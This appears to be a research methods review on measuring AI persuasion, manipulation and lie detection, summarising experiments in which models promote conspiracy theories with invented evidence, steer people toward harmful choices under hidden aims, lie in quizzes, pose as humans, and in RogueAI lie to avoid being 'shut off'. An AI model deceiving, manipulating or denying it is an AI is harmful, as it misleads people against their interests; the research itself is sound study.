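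Other actions also changed, some only slightly. In the first experiment, people who had talked with the persuasive AI gave the organisation 8 pence more of their bonus on average. When they could redirect the money they had raised to another charity, they were 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave it with the organisation. In a dull task that earned money for the organisation, they clicked a button 2.3 more times out of a possible 100, but this result depended partly on a single petition about child poverty.

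The AI changed opinions as well as actions, but the versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. In the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one. In the second experiment, the correlation was 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies.

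These correlations are imprecise because they rest on so few data points. A rough 95% confidence interval for the second runs from −0.6 to 0.8, so the relationship could still be strong. The strategies also had similar effects on signing, between 16.2 and 23.7 points, which left little variation for opinion change to predict.

The results for factual information are more convincing. Telling the AI to give people facts and evidence about the issue was one of the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures. Participants also rated how much they had learned. Across the versions of the AI, these ratings correlated strongly with the effect on opinions (0.87 and 0.85 in the two experiments) but not with the effect on signing (−0.15 and −0.16).

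The correlations compare versions of the AI, not individuals, so a person's beliefs may still affect their actions. An exploratory analysis suggests one reason for the mismatch. Opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing increased mostly among people who did. Supporters may need a reminder or encouragement more than another argument, and a study that recorded only ratings could miss the AI's effect on them.

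Akbulut and colleagues' petition test is less suitable for comparing belief with action, because its procedure links the two measures. Participants saw a petition only for the side they favoured at the end, so anyone the model had failed to persuade had no chance to sign for the model's side.

A choice doesn't show why someone made it, since a person may sign a petition just to end an awkward request. Choices can also miss people who changed their minds but had no spare money or didn't want to share an email address. It is best to record both a choice and a rating, as Hackenburg and colleagues did in their separate comparison of AI with human experts, where one outcome was real donations to charity.

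### Accuracy, gain and loss

To tell whether an AI left people better informed, researchers need questions with known answers, because ratings and signatures alone don't show this. Suppose participants rate how likely a claim is to be true on a scale from 0 to 100, and an AI moves their average from 60 to 70. The persuasion effect is 10 points whether or not the claim is true, but the average error falls from 40 points to 30 if the claim is true and rises from 60 to 70 if it is false.

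The accuracy of participants' final beliefs is a particularly useful measure for studying deception, because an AI can mislead people with statements that are all true. Fact-checking the transcript would not detect this. The measure is limited because many important disagreements have no correct answer. For example, there is no correct rating for a petition on electoral reform, although a researcher could still test whether people came away with accurate beliefs about how the present system works.

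An accurate belief can harm a person and a false one can be harmless, so researchers need to measure the person's gain or loss separately. Akbulut and colleagues point out that successful manipulation has a harmful outcome only if the change goes against the person's interests. Their experiments measured how much people changed but couldn't establish whether the change was bad for them, since a risky fund, for example, might suit one investor and not another.

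Researchers can measure how much people lose by being persuaded if they fix the value of each choice in advance. Suppose option A pays £2, option B pays £1, and the AI argues for B. If 70% of the control group choose A, they earn £1.70 on average. If only 50% of the people who talked with the AI choose A, they earn £1.50 on average, so the conversation cost them an average of 20 pence each. This is the same subtraction used to calculate the persuasion effect, with money as the outcome. Researchers have to keep such losses small for ethical reasons, and the measure leaves out harms like embarrassment or lost time.

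### Trust and confidence

Participants can also say how much they trusted the AI. This helps to show whether they noticed that it was pushing them and whether they might listen to it again, but not whether the trust was deserved. In Akbulut and colleagues' public policy studies, participants rated on a five-point scale whether the chatbot had given "a balanced and objective perspective". The average was 3.70 for the AI with only a covert goal and 3.50 for the one told to manipulate them. Both averages were above the midpoint, although both models had instructions to argue for one side.

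Measuring trust is more informative when the AI is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, because researchers can then check whether people follow its good advice more often than its bad advice. If people trust the AI highly in both cases, it is more dangerous than its average trust rating suggests.

Confidence is how sure people are of their own belief. A conversation can make someone much more certain of their answer without changing it, or raise doubts that haven't yet changed it. A single agreement scale mixes belief with confidence, since a move from 60 to 90 could mean a more extreme opinion or just a firmer one. Asking about certainty separately avoids this. When the correct answer is known, researchers can also compare confidence with accuracy to see whether an AI has made people surer without making them more often right.

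### Telling lies from truths

In lie-detection experiments, the percentage of correct judgements hides an important difference between judges. Suppose two people each assess 100 liars and 100 truth-tellers.

| | Liars called liars | Truth-tellers called liars | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 40 | 20 | 40 + 80 = 120 of 200 |
| Judge B | 65 | 45 | 65 + 55 = 120 of 200 |

Both are 60% accurate. But Judge A believes 70% of the speakers and Judge B only 45%.

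Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell lies from truths from the readiness to call someone a liar. It assumes that each speaker seems dishonest to the judge to some degree, and that these impressions form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, one for truth-tellers and one for liars, who seem more dishonest on average. The judge picks a cut-off and calls everyone beyond it a liar. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. Bias (c) is the distance of the cut-off from the midpoint between them.

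Both come from two proportions. H is the share of liars that the judge calls liars, and F is the share of truth-tellers that the judge calls liars. The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1.

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

For Judge A, z(0.40) is −0.253 and z(0.20) is −0.842:

d′ = −0.253 − (−0.842) ≈ 0.59

c = −½ × (−0.253 − 0.842) ≈ 0.55

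For Judge B, z(0.65) is 0.385 and z(0.45) is −0.126:

d′ = 0.385 − (−0.126) ≈ 0.51

c = −½ × (0.385 − 0.126) ≈ −0.13

A positive c means the judge needs a strong impression of dishonesty before calling someone a liar. Judge A therefore has a truth bias, while Judge B leans slightly towards suspicion. With only 100 speakers of each kind, the small difference in d′ could easily be due to chance, but the difference in bias is far too large to be.

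Bias matters because accuracy depends on how many speakers are lying. If only 10 speakers in 100 were liars, Judge A would be right about 76% of the time and Judge B about 56%, even though neither judge's ability had changed. Someone who believed everybody would be right 90% of the time without detecting any lies. So a cut-off that counts as a truth bias in an experiment where half the speakers lie may be sensible in everyday life.

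When language models judge whether statements are true, their bias can vary widely even if their overall accuracy barely changes. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) had four models judge 700 written statements, with or without access to published work on one of seven theories of deception. Overall accuracy was 54.5% with this material and 54.6% without it. But the share of statements that the models called true ranged from 32.2% with a theory that directs attention to checkable details to 88.1% with a theory that people believe each other by default.

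The same distinction applies when people judge an AI. If participants believe 60% of an AI's lies, the AI may be a skilled liar, or the participants may believe 60% of everything they hear. An experiment needs the AI to tell the truth in some conversations and lie in others, because researchers need both to calculate d′ and c. The formulas also fail if a judge catches every liar or never accuses a truth-teller, since z is infinite at 0 and 1. A common remedy is to add half a case to each count of "liar" judgements and one case to each total.

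### Scoring hidden-role games

The result of a hidden-role game depends on more than social skill. A player who remembers every vote and knows the usual strategies can do well without reading the other players. Teammates may win the game for a weak player or lose it for a strong one, and some combinations of roles favour one side from the start. Win rates also take many games to estimate, because each game yields only one win or loss per team.

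Researchers can learn more than the win rate shows by privately asking every player, after each round, how likely each of the others is to be on the hidden side. In a game with six players, two of whom are spies, a loyal player with no information should give each of the other five a 40% chance of being a spy. If the AI is a spy and the loyal players' average suspicion of it falls to 20% over three rounds, it is deceiving them successfully. Its side might still lose because the other spy makes a mistake, and the game would then count only as a loss in the win rate.

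The AI's own suspicions show how well it reads people. If it is loyal and rates the real spies 70% likely to be spies on average, and the other loyal players 20%, it can tell them apart. But it may have worked this out from the votes rather than from anything people said. Asking players for their suspicions immediately before and after each discussion helps to separate the two, because any change comes from the conversation or from thinking during it.

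These questions can affect the game by making players more suspicious. Players may also misreport their suspicions if they think others will see them, so the answers should be private, with a small reward for accuracy. Several ratings from one game are not independent, so asking more often does not replace playing more games.

Another option is to design a game whose outcome depends on one social skill. The secret-keeping games that Gausen describes, which had 16,000 participants, come close to this. The AI systems were better than people at extracting the secrets. Whether a secret came out measures that skill much more directly than whether a team won.

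### Matching measures to questions

| Research question | Main measure | What else to record |
|---|---|---|
| Does the AI change opinions? | Difference in ratings between treated and control groups | Ratings before the conversation |
| Does it get people to act? | Difference in signatures, donations or other real choices | Opinions, and who was already a supporter |
| Does it mislead people? | Accuracy of final beliefs on questions with known answers | True and false statements in the transcript |
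| Does it leave people worse off? | Difference in earnings or another outcome with a fixed value | Which option the AI argued for |
| Do people trust it too much? | How often they follow its good and bad advice | Trust ratings and confidence |
| How often does it manipulate? | Share of replies containing a manipulative tactic | Human checks on the judge's labels |
| Can people detect its lies? | d′ and c | Judgements of its true statements as well as its lies |
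| Is it socially skilled in a hidden-role game? | Changes in suspicion during discussion | Votes, roles and final results |

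## Setting up a persuasion experiment with one person and one AI

Most experiments on AI persuasion follow the same steps. Researchers choose a topic, ask participants for a first rating, assign them at random to a conversation, ask for a second rating and then explain what the experiment was about. A bad choice at any step can distort the result, and it often leaves signs in the data.

### The topic

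Participants' first ratings should leave room for movement on the scale. If most participants already agree with a claim, even an excellent persuader can't raise their ratings much (a ceiling effect). Similarly, an AI that argues against a claim hardly anyone believes can't lower ratings much (a floor effect). First ratings that bunch at one end of the scale are a warning sign. The first experiment in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* used ten political positions with moderate public support, some left-wing and some right-wing.

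Testing only a handful of topics can still give misleading results. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with expert humans on ten policy issues, the AI's lead ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points across issues. The later experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* used 697 positions, so their results depended less on any single position.

Participants can also supply the topic. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked each participant to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and kept only people who rated its truth between 25 and 75 out of 100. This left room for ratings to move in either direction, but the results don't cover convinced believers or firm sceptics.

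### The first rating

One odd word can affect the answers to a single question, so it is safer to average the answers to several. Hackenburg and colleagues used three ratings per issue, as did *Levers*. If a scale is unreliable, individual participants' ratings in the control group will shift up or down between the two measurements even though nobody has tried to persuade them.

AI-written questions need checking. Costello and colleagues had a model restate each participant's theory as a single sentence to rate, but in a few cases the model wrote the official account instead. A higher rating then meant less belief in the conspiracy, so they had to reverse those scores. If researchers miss such errors, successful persuasion looks as if it backfired.

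This is also the time to remove inattentive participants. After the conversation, a participant's inattention may be a reaction to their assigned partner, so excluding inattentive people then can make the groups differ.

### Random assignment

Software should assign participants to groups as late as possible, ideally just before the conversation starts, so that earlier dropouts can't differ between groups. Clear differences between the groups' first ratings suggest that the assignment went wrong. Unequal dropout after assignment is another warning sign. In two of Hackenburg and colleagues' four experiments, people with human partners were more likely to leave before the final rating. The losses were small (3.5% to 5.0% in each experiment), and the AI's advantage remained in an analysis that made pessimistic assumptions about who had left.

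Costello and colleagues used no control group, because earlier research had found almost no change among people who chatted about something else. They could still compare an AI that argued for a theory with one that argued against it, but the size of each separate effect is less certain. Suppose that just thinking about a theory raises belief by 1 point. A true effect of 12 points in each direction would then look like a rise of 13 and a fall of 11. The difference between the groups would still be 24 points, but promoting the theory would wrongly appear easier than debunking it.

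The result of comparing an AI with people depends heavily on what those people do. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compared a chatbot with polished campaign advertisements lasting 30 to 60 seconds and found no evidence that the chatbot was more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with people typing in a chat window and found a large AI advantage. The experiments also differ in other ways, so the choice of human comparison may not be the only reason for the different results.

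### The conversation

Researchers can limit a conversation by time or by turns, where a turn is one message from the participant and one reply. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), participants had to stay for at least 30 seconds, and the software moved chatbot users on after 500 seconds. Hackenburg and colleagues allowed 2 to 10 turns. Sabour, Liu and colleagues required at least 10 turns in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025).

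A time limit gives slow typists less of the treatment, and a high minimum length can keep people in the conversation after they have lost interest. If many conversations stop at exactly the minimum or break off in the middle of an argument, the limits may be wrong. Researchers should not simply drop the short conversations, since people who leave early may be the ones the AI failed to interest.

Researchers also need to check that the AI followed its instructions. An average effect near zero could mean that the AI's arguments failed or that it never made any. Costello and colleagues used a model to judge whether each conversation contained a real attempt to persuade, and its judgements matched those of human coders 84% of the time.

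### The second rating and the debriefing

Participants should answer the original questions again immediately after the conversation, before any questions about their partner. Rating the strength of the arguments first could influence their answers about the issue.

A later follow-up measures how much of the effect lasts. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. They argue that effects lasting for months are hard to explain as participants saying what researchers want to hear. That seems reasonable for the part of the effect that lasted, but the argument applies less to the much larger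 part that disappeared.

The debriefing has to come after the last rating of the session, or it will undo the effect before anyone measures it. Researchers should correct false claims right after that rating, so follow-ups can't show how long those claims would have kept misleading people.

### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg and colleagues used this procedure to test whether AI can persuade better than skilled, highly motivated people. Between October 2025 and May 2026, they ran four preregistered experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as targets. The first three experiments measured opinions on UK policy, and the fourth measured donations. The AI systems included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In the opinion experiments, the researchers instructed the AI systems to persuade by providing information.

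All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The "best crowd-workers" below were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 people who competed in a four-round persuasion tournament. Effects are in points on a 100-point scale, relative to a control group that chatted about a neutral topic.

| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Their effect | AI's lead |
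|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crowd-workers | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best crowd-workers | 87 | 3 hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Saw the issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | Chose the issues and did 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | About 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

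Lack of motivation probably doesn't explain these results. In every group except the ordinary crowd-workers, the top four persuaders won prizes of £1,000, £750, £500 and £250. The debaters and the best crowd-workers also earned an average bonus of £8 to £10 per conversation, based on how well they did relative to the AI.

No individual persuader beat the AI either. The highest of 318 individual estimates was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI in the first two experiments. These estimates pull each persuader's score towards their group's average, which could hide an exceptional persuader. But an analysis without this adjustment found only three persuaders who seemed significantly better than the AI, when chance alone would have produced about 16 if everyone had been exactly as good as the AI.

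In the coaching study, 43 debaters returned to practise against the AI that had beaten them. They could read its instructions, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards, their messages were 19% longer and they made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant. When the researchers estimated the AI's performance separately for each experiment, its lead over the debaters was 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after. No group of debaters returned without coaching, so the improvement could have come from experience.

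In the donation study, 18 canvassers from Appco UK competed against Claude Opus 4.6 to raise money for Save the Children, a charity for which the firm had raised over £800,000. Each of 2,888 participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. The AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence over the control group's, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers. That ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence is much more precise, with a range of 11.3 to 18.1 pence. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much participants gave.

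### What the speed and length test shows

In the first experiment, debaters took about 95 seconds to write an average reply of 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether this difference explained the AI's lead by adding a version that had to write at human speed and length, with targets of 92 seconds and 51 words per message.

The delay was easy to impose, but the models kept missing the word count. The researchers therefore reset the target each day:

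target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

E is the average length of the debaters' messages, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the planned sample already collected. If E is 51 and the model has averaged 59 words halfway through, the new target is (51 − 0.5 × 59) / 0.5 = 43 words. If the model's remaining messages average 43 words, its overall average will be 51.

The restricted AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted one and no more persuasive than the coached debaters (estimated difference 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Participants got one version of the AI or the other at random, so the restrictions must have caused the drop.

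The test changed speed and length together, so it is harder to tell which restriction mattered. The restricted AI also still wrote more than the coached debaters, roughly 350 words per conversation compared with 280, because its conversations averaged 6.4 turns and theirs averaged 4.7. If the totals had been equal, the debaters might have done slightly better.

Hackenburg and colleagues think that AI is more persuasive because it delivers more information. The restrictions cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Participants' ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were fell by almost 12 points each, while their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by about 6 or 7. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

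This is good evidence, but the number of claims never varied on its own. Long, fast messages may also persuade people by looking impressive or leaving them less time to think of objections. A more precise test would keep speed and length fixed and change only how many claims the AI makes.

### What makes one AI more persuasive than another

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* tests a wide range of possible causes of persuasion, with 76,977 UK adults, 19 AI models and 707 political positions. It varies several features at once to study many research questions with a single set of participants.

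| Change | Added persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power in basic training | 1.6 |
| Extra training on 9,000 highly persuasive conversations | 0.3 (not significant) |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.3 |
| The same method with commercial models | 0.6 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 |
| Personalisation | 0.4 |
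| An instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with "Be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |

The computing power used in basic training is a measure of a model's size. Companies also train their models further before release, in ways they don't disclose, which makes it difficult to isolate the effect of size. The cleanest estimate, 1.8 points for each tenfold increase in computing power, comes from open models that all received the same further training.

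Further training can affect a model's persuasiveness more than its size does. The two versions of GPT-4o were thought to be the same size, yet the gap between them was greater than the 3.2 points predicted for a hundredfold increase in computing power. The reply-picking method raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, which is close to the older GPT-4o. People with modest resources could therefore build a highly persuasive model.

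Personalisation had surprisingly little effect, given how much people worry about it. The researchers gave models participants' initial views and reasons, and in some conditions their age, politics and other details, but the gain never exceeded 1 point. Telling models to use facts and evidence helped more, and was the most effective of eight strategies, ahead of storytelling and appeals to moral values.

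The extra information was often less accurate. Over the whole project, 81% of the AI's claims were accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, 62% were accurate when it was told to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% when it was given other instructions. The reply-picking method also lowered accuracy in open models by 2.2 percentage points.

The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of persuasion rather than its cause. When researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. *How do AI models persuade?*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of the project, suggests that a model asked for many facts may run out of reliable ones. People don't seem to notice the false claims. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner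 had lied.

### Truthful and deceptive persuasion in one experiment

To compare honest and dishonest persuasion fairly, researchers need questions with known answers and a persuader who is randomly assigned to argue for the right answer on some and the wrong answer on others. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) did this with a ten-question quiz. Each question had two possible answers and was either a trivia question, a trick question or a forecast whose outcome would soon be known. The 888 quiz takers worked either alone or with a persuader, who was either a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

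Quiz takers earned more money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned more when quiz takers chose the answer the persuaders argued for. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and that the advice might not be helpful.

| Partner | Correct when the partner argued for the right answer | Correct when the partner argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 78.0% | 62.4% |
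| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Quiz takers who worked alone answered 70.2% of the questions correctly. Claude therefore raised accuracy more than people did when it was honest and lowered it more when it was dishonest.

Claude lowered accuracy by 15.1 points when deceiving people and raised it by 12.2 when informing them. These changes don't show that it was better at deceiving, because accuracy had much less room to rise than to fall. Claude achieved two-fifths of the maximum of about 30 points that honest persuasion could add, and roughly a fifth of the 70 or so that deception could remove. Liu and colleagues recommend using questions that about half of people get right, which would make the two directions easier to compare.

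When an experiment mixes honest and dishonest advice, people learn from being misled. Claude started about 13 points ahead of human persuaders at getting its answer chosen, but lost about 1 point of that lead with each question, mainly because of questions on which it argued for the wrong answer. Random ordering keeps this from favouring either kind of advice, but the average over ten questions probably understates how well an AI's first lie works.

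Liu and colleagues also found signs that Claude persuaded people partly by sounding certain, with words such as "completely" and "totally". Hackenburg and colleagues checked this explanation in conversations from their own study. The AI used fewer such words than people did, so sounding certain in this way can't explain why the AI was more persuasive in that study.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

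Costello and colleagues tested persuasion on conspiracy theories, which people care about more than trivia. In four experiments with 3,996 Americans, an AI argued either for or against the theory that each participant had named. Automated fact-checking classified 91% of the theories in the first three experiments as false. The instructions allowed the AI to invent evidence in every experiment except the third.

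| Experiment | AI | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| 2 | Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| 3 | Standard GPT-4o with an instruction to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| 4 | Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| 4 | Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

In the first two experiments, neither side had a significant advantage on average. But in the first, 16% of people who heard arguments against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it.

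The instruction to be accurate cut the promotional effect by about two-thirds and left the debunking effect almost unchanged. This was partly because GPT-4o didn't argue for the theory in 14.8% of the conversations where it was supposed to, and belief fell by 14.4 points in those. Even when it did argue for the theory, its effect was only 64% of what it had been in the second experiment. The two experiments used separate samples with different average ages (59 and 48), so comparing them gives weaker evidence than random assignment would. But the debunking effects were similar, and age did not reliably predict who changed their mind.

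This seems to conflict with the evidence that false claims are no more persuasive than true ones. A likely explanation is that plenty of true facts support each side of a political question, but fewer support a false conspiracy theory. The AI could still promote the theory to some extent by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out the context.

The table leaves out the fourth model in the last experiment, GPT-5.2, which mostly refused to promote a theory when instructed to. It argued against the theory in 62.5% of these conversations and declined outright in another 15.6%, and belief fell by 14.0 points. The other three models tried to promote the theory in 88% to 97% of conversations.

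When a model refuses in some conversations, researchers have to decide whether to count them. Counting every conversation shows what happens when someone gives a model these instructions. Excluding refusals gives a closer estimate of how persuasive the model is when it tries, but the groups may no longer be comparable, since a model may refuse to defend the least plausible theories. It is best to report both results.

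Everyone who heard arguments for a theory then had a second conversation, in which GPT-4o rebutted the false claims from the first. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. One participant's belief that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99 after the first conversation, then fell to 10 after the second. The correction worked in the short term, but participants had just learned that the AI had misled them, and nobody measured whether their new views lasted.

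### Hidden aims in everyday advice

An AI can also steer people while appearing to help them. Sabour and colleagues gave 233 people hypothetical financial decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or emotional ones, such as handling a conflict with a friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants discussed the options with one of three versions of GPT-4o. One tried to help, one had a hidden aim of steering them towards a particular harmful option, and one had the same aim plus a list of psychological tactics.

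| Version of GPT-4o | Harmful shifts in financial decisions | Harmful shifts in emotional decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The study's abstract gives slightly different financial figures for the first two versions (35.8% and 62.3%), but the pattern is the same. The list of tactics had no additional effect here, much as explicit instructions to manipulate made little difference in Google DeepMind's public policy experiments.

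The gap between the helpful and manipulative versions reflects both manipulation and good advice, because the helpful AI led many people to the good option and the other groups missed that advice. A group that decided without any AI would separate the two effects. The main statistical tests also seem to treat the 699 decisions as independent, although each person made three, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The differences are large enough that this probably doesn't change the conclusion.

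### When nobody tells the model to persuade

In most of these experiments, researchers instructed the AI to persuade. The results therefore show how well a chatbot persuades when told to, not how likely it is to try when someone simply asks it about taxes or vaccines. A 13-point effect is not an estimate of the influence of an ordinary chat. Some instructions also make deception unusually easy to justify. For example, Liu and colleagues told Claude that its partner had agreed to a role-playing game in which lying was "part of the fun".

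But many real persuaders will have instructions too. A campaign or shop that sets up a chatbot decides what the chatbot should argue for, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI for text conversations with the public. An experiment that gives the model instructions is the right test for these cases, provided the model is free to refuse, as GPT-5.2 did.

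Hackenburg and colleagues also cite research suggesting that ordinary conversations with chatbots can shift political views. Researchers can test this directly by adding a group that discusses the same topic with the model under its normal settings. Because the model hasn't been told which side to argue, its effects may cancel out in the average. If it moves half the participants up by 5 points and half down by 5, the average change is zero. Researchers can ask the model for its view in advance and preregister the prediction that participants will move towards it, or they can test whether ratings change more in either direction than in the control group.

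A persuasion experiment needs a comparison group that has no AI. In Sabour and colleagues' experiment, more than a quarter of participants' financial decisions shifted towards a harmful option, or from one harmful option to another, after a conversation with the helpful AI. Without such a group, we can't tell how many of those shifts the AI caused.

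## Testing lying and lie detection in live conversation

In most persuasion experiments, the AI chooses how honest to be. In lie-detection experiments, researchers give one party (the speaker) a fact and instructions either to be honest about it or to lie. The other party (the questioner) asks questions and then guesses the truth. Because the researchers know who is lying, they can count how often the questioner notices.

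Suppose each speaker reads one of two short stories and a brief summary of the other. Software randomly assigns half the speakers to say truthfully which story they read and the rest to claim they read the other one. The questioner has read both stories and has five minutes to ask about the plot. The questioner earns £1 for correctly guessing whether the speaker is lying, and the speaker earns £1 if the questioner believes the claim. An honest speaker and the questioner therefore win or lose together, while a liar can win only if the questioner loses.

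Honest speakers need this payment as much as liars do. Without it, honest speakers might give short, careless answers, and the questioner could pick out the liars by their extra effort. An AI can't spend money, so its instructions have to give it the goal of being believed, whether it is lying or not.

Researchers can order the speaker to lie or just allow it. If they order it, they know which claims should be false, but someone still needs to check the transcript for speakers who disobeyed. Allowing it is closer to everyday life, where liars tell the truth most of the time, but a questioner may then fail to identify a "liar" who never said anything false.

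### Four pairings

A person or an AI can take either role.

| Speaker | Questioner | What the pairing shows |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | How well people deceive and catch each other (the human baseline for both roles) |
| AI | Person | Whether people can catch the AI's lies |
| Person | AI | Whether the AI can catch people's lies or draw out their secrets |
| AI | AI | How models do against one another |

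A pairing of speaker and questioner is most informative when compared with another that differs in only one role. If human questioners catch 55% of human liars but only 45% of AI liars, and wrongly accuse honest humans and honest AIs equally often, the AI is the better liar.

The AI-only pairing is the hardest to interpret. *Study Shows Strategic Weakness in AI During Deception Games* (Center for Autonomy at UT Austin, 2025) describes AIs playing The Chameleon, a board game in which one player must work out a secret word from the others' clues. The AI in that role guessed the word about 87% of the time. The researchers concluded that models are good at inferring hidden information and bad at withholding it. But the 87% could come from a good guesser, careless clue-givers or both, and putting people in one of the roles would help show which.

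*Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) shows that a model can reveal a secret even when it tries to hide it. Models wrote stories while holding a secret word, and a model guesser then tried to pick the word from two options. When the writers were told not to mention or hint at the word, the guesser was right 78.1% of the time with Claude Opus 4.6 and 41.9% with GPT-5.4. When they were told to avoid every association with the word, the rates fell to 25.0% and 8.8%.

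Rates fell this far below 50% because the writers avoided the word so thoroughly that the guesser kept picking the wrong option. Someone who knew this could have reversed the guesses and been right 91% of the time with GPT-5.4. Even after a hint to look for conspicuous absences, the guesser was right only 59.5% of the time with Opus 4.6 and 42.9% with GPT-5.4. Researchers should therefore treat a detection rate well below chance as a sign of leaked information, just like one well above it.

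### Keeping a secret from an AI

In the UK AI Security Institute's secret-keeping games, the 16,000 participants had an incentive to withhold information if their partner was an AI. Gausen calls the AI systems "superhuman" at extracting secrets, but the talk gives no success rates, so it doesn't show how large their lead over people was.

Under this incentive, participants have to work out whether their partner is a person or an AI, then protect the secret if it is an AI. The AI can win by passing for a person or by asking clever questions of someone who already suspects it. Telling a random half of the participants what their partner is would show how much each route contributes to the AI's wins.

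Recognising an AI is harder for people who rely on asking whether it is one. When the AI Security Institute asked 784 people in 49 countries how they would find out what they were talking to, only 31% chose a direct question such as "Are you an AI?" Others preferred to ask about personal matters, such as whether their partner was married. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, instructed GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 to pose as a person, then asked each model five direct questions 20 times. No reply identified the model as an AI. Direct questions therefore don't expose a model that follows such instructions, although newer models may refuse them.

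The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), a summary of two years of research, covers a later set of experiments, with 5,060 conversations between "detectives" and "targets" involving people and 35 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. These can't be the same data as the 16,000-person games, because Gausen gave the talk on 1 December 2025, before the newest of these models were released, and 5,060 two-party conversations can involve at most 10,120 people. The two datasets may still belong to one programme and share some conversations.

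Testing 35 models can show whether newer models are better at lying or detecting lies, but it is less useful for ranking similar models. If each conversation involved one model, there were about 145 conversations per model, so each model's success rate has a margin of error of around 8 percentage points. A fair comparison of old and new models also requires people to face both during the same period, because people may get better at dealing with AI as they gain experience.

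### Catching an AI that may lie

In *RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026), a human player interrogates two AI suspects about an invented crime, such as an offensive email sent from a festival's account. The player knows that exactly one suspect has permission to lie. After asking each suspect up to four questions, the player decides which one to "shut off". Both suspects run on GPT-4.1 and have the goal of avoiding shutdown, and neither sees what the other says.

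Having players choose between two suspects, rather than judge one speaker at a time, keeps truth bias (the tendency to believe people) from affecting the score, because a player can't believe both suspects or accuse both. Random guessing is also right exactly 50% of the time. The format is less realistic, though, since people rarely know that exactly one of two speakers may be lying.

Visitors to a three-day science festival in Italy began 467 games and finished 415. They picked the right suspect in 235 of the finished games (56.6%). If the games are independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 61%, so players did slightly but detectably better than chance. The same person could play more than once, which would make the true interval somewhat wider.

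Accuracy was 59.9% for the email case, 55.4% for a theft of bank passwords and 46.7% for a story in which the liar also impersonated a superhero, but the differences were not statistically significant. Asking more questions did not clearly help, as players who asked all eight questions were right 56.4% of the time.

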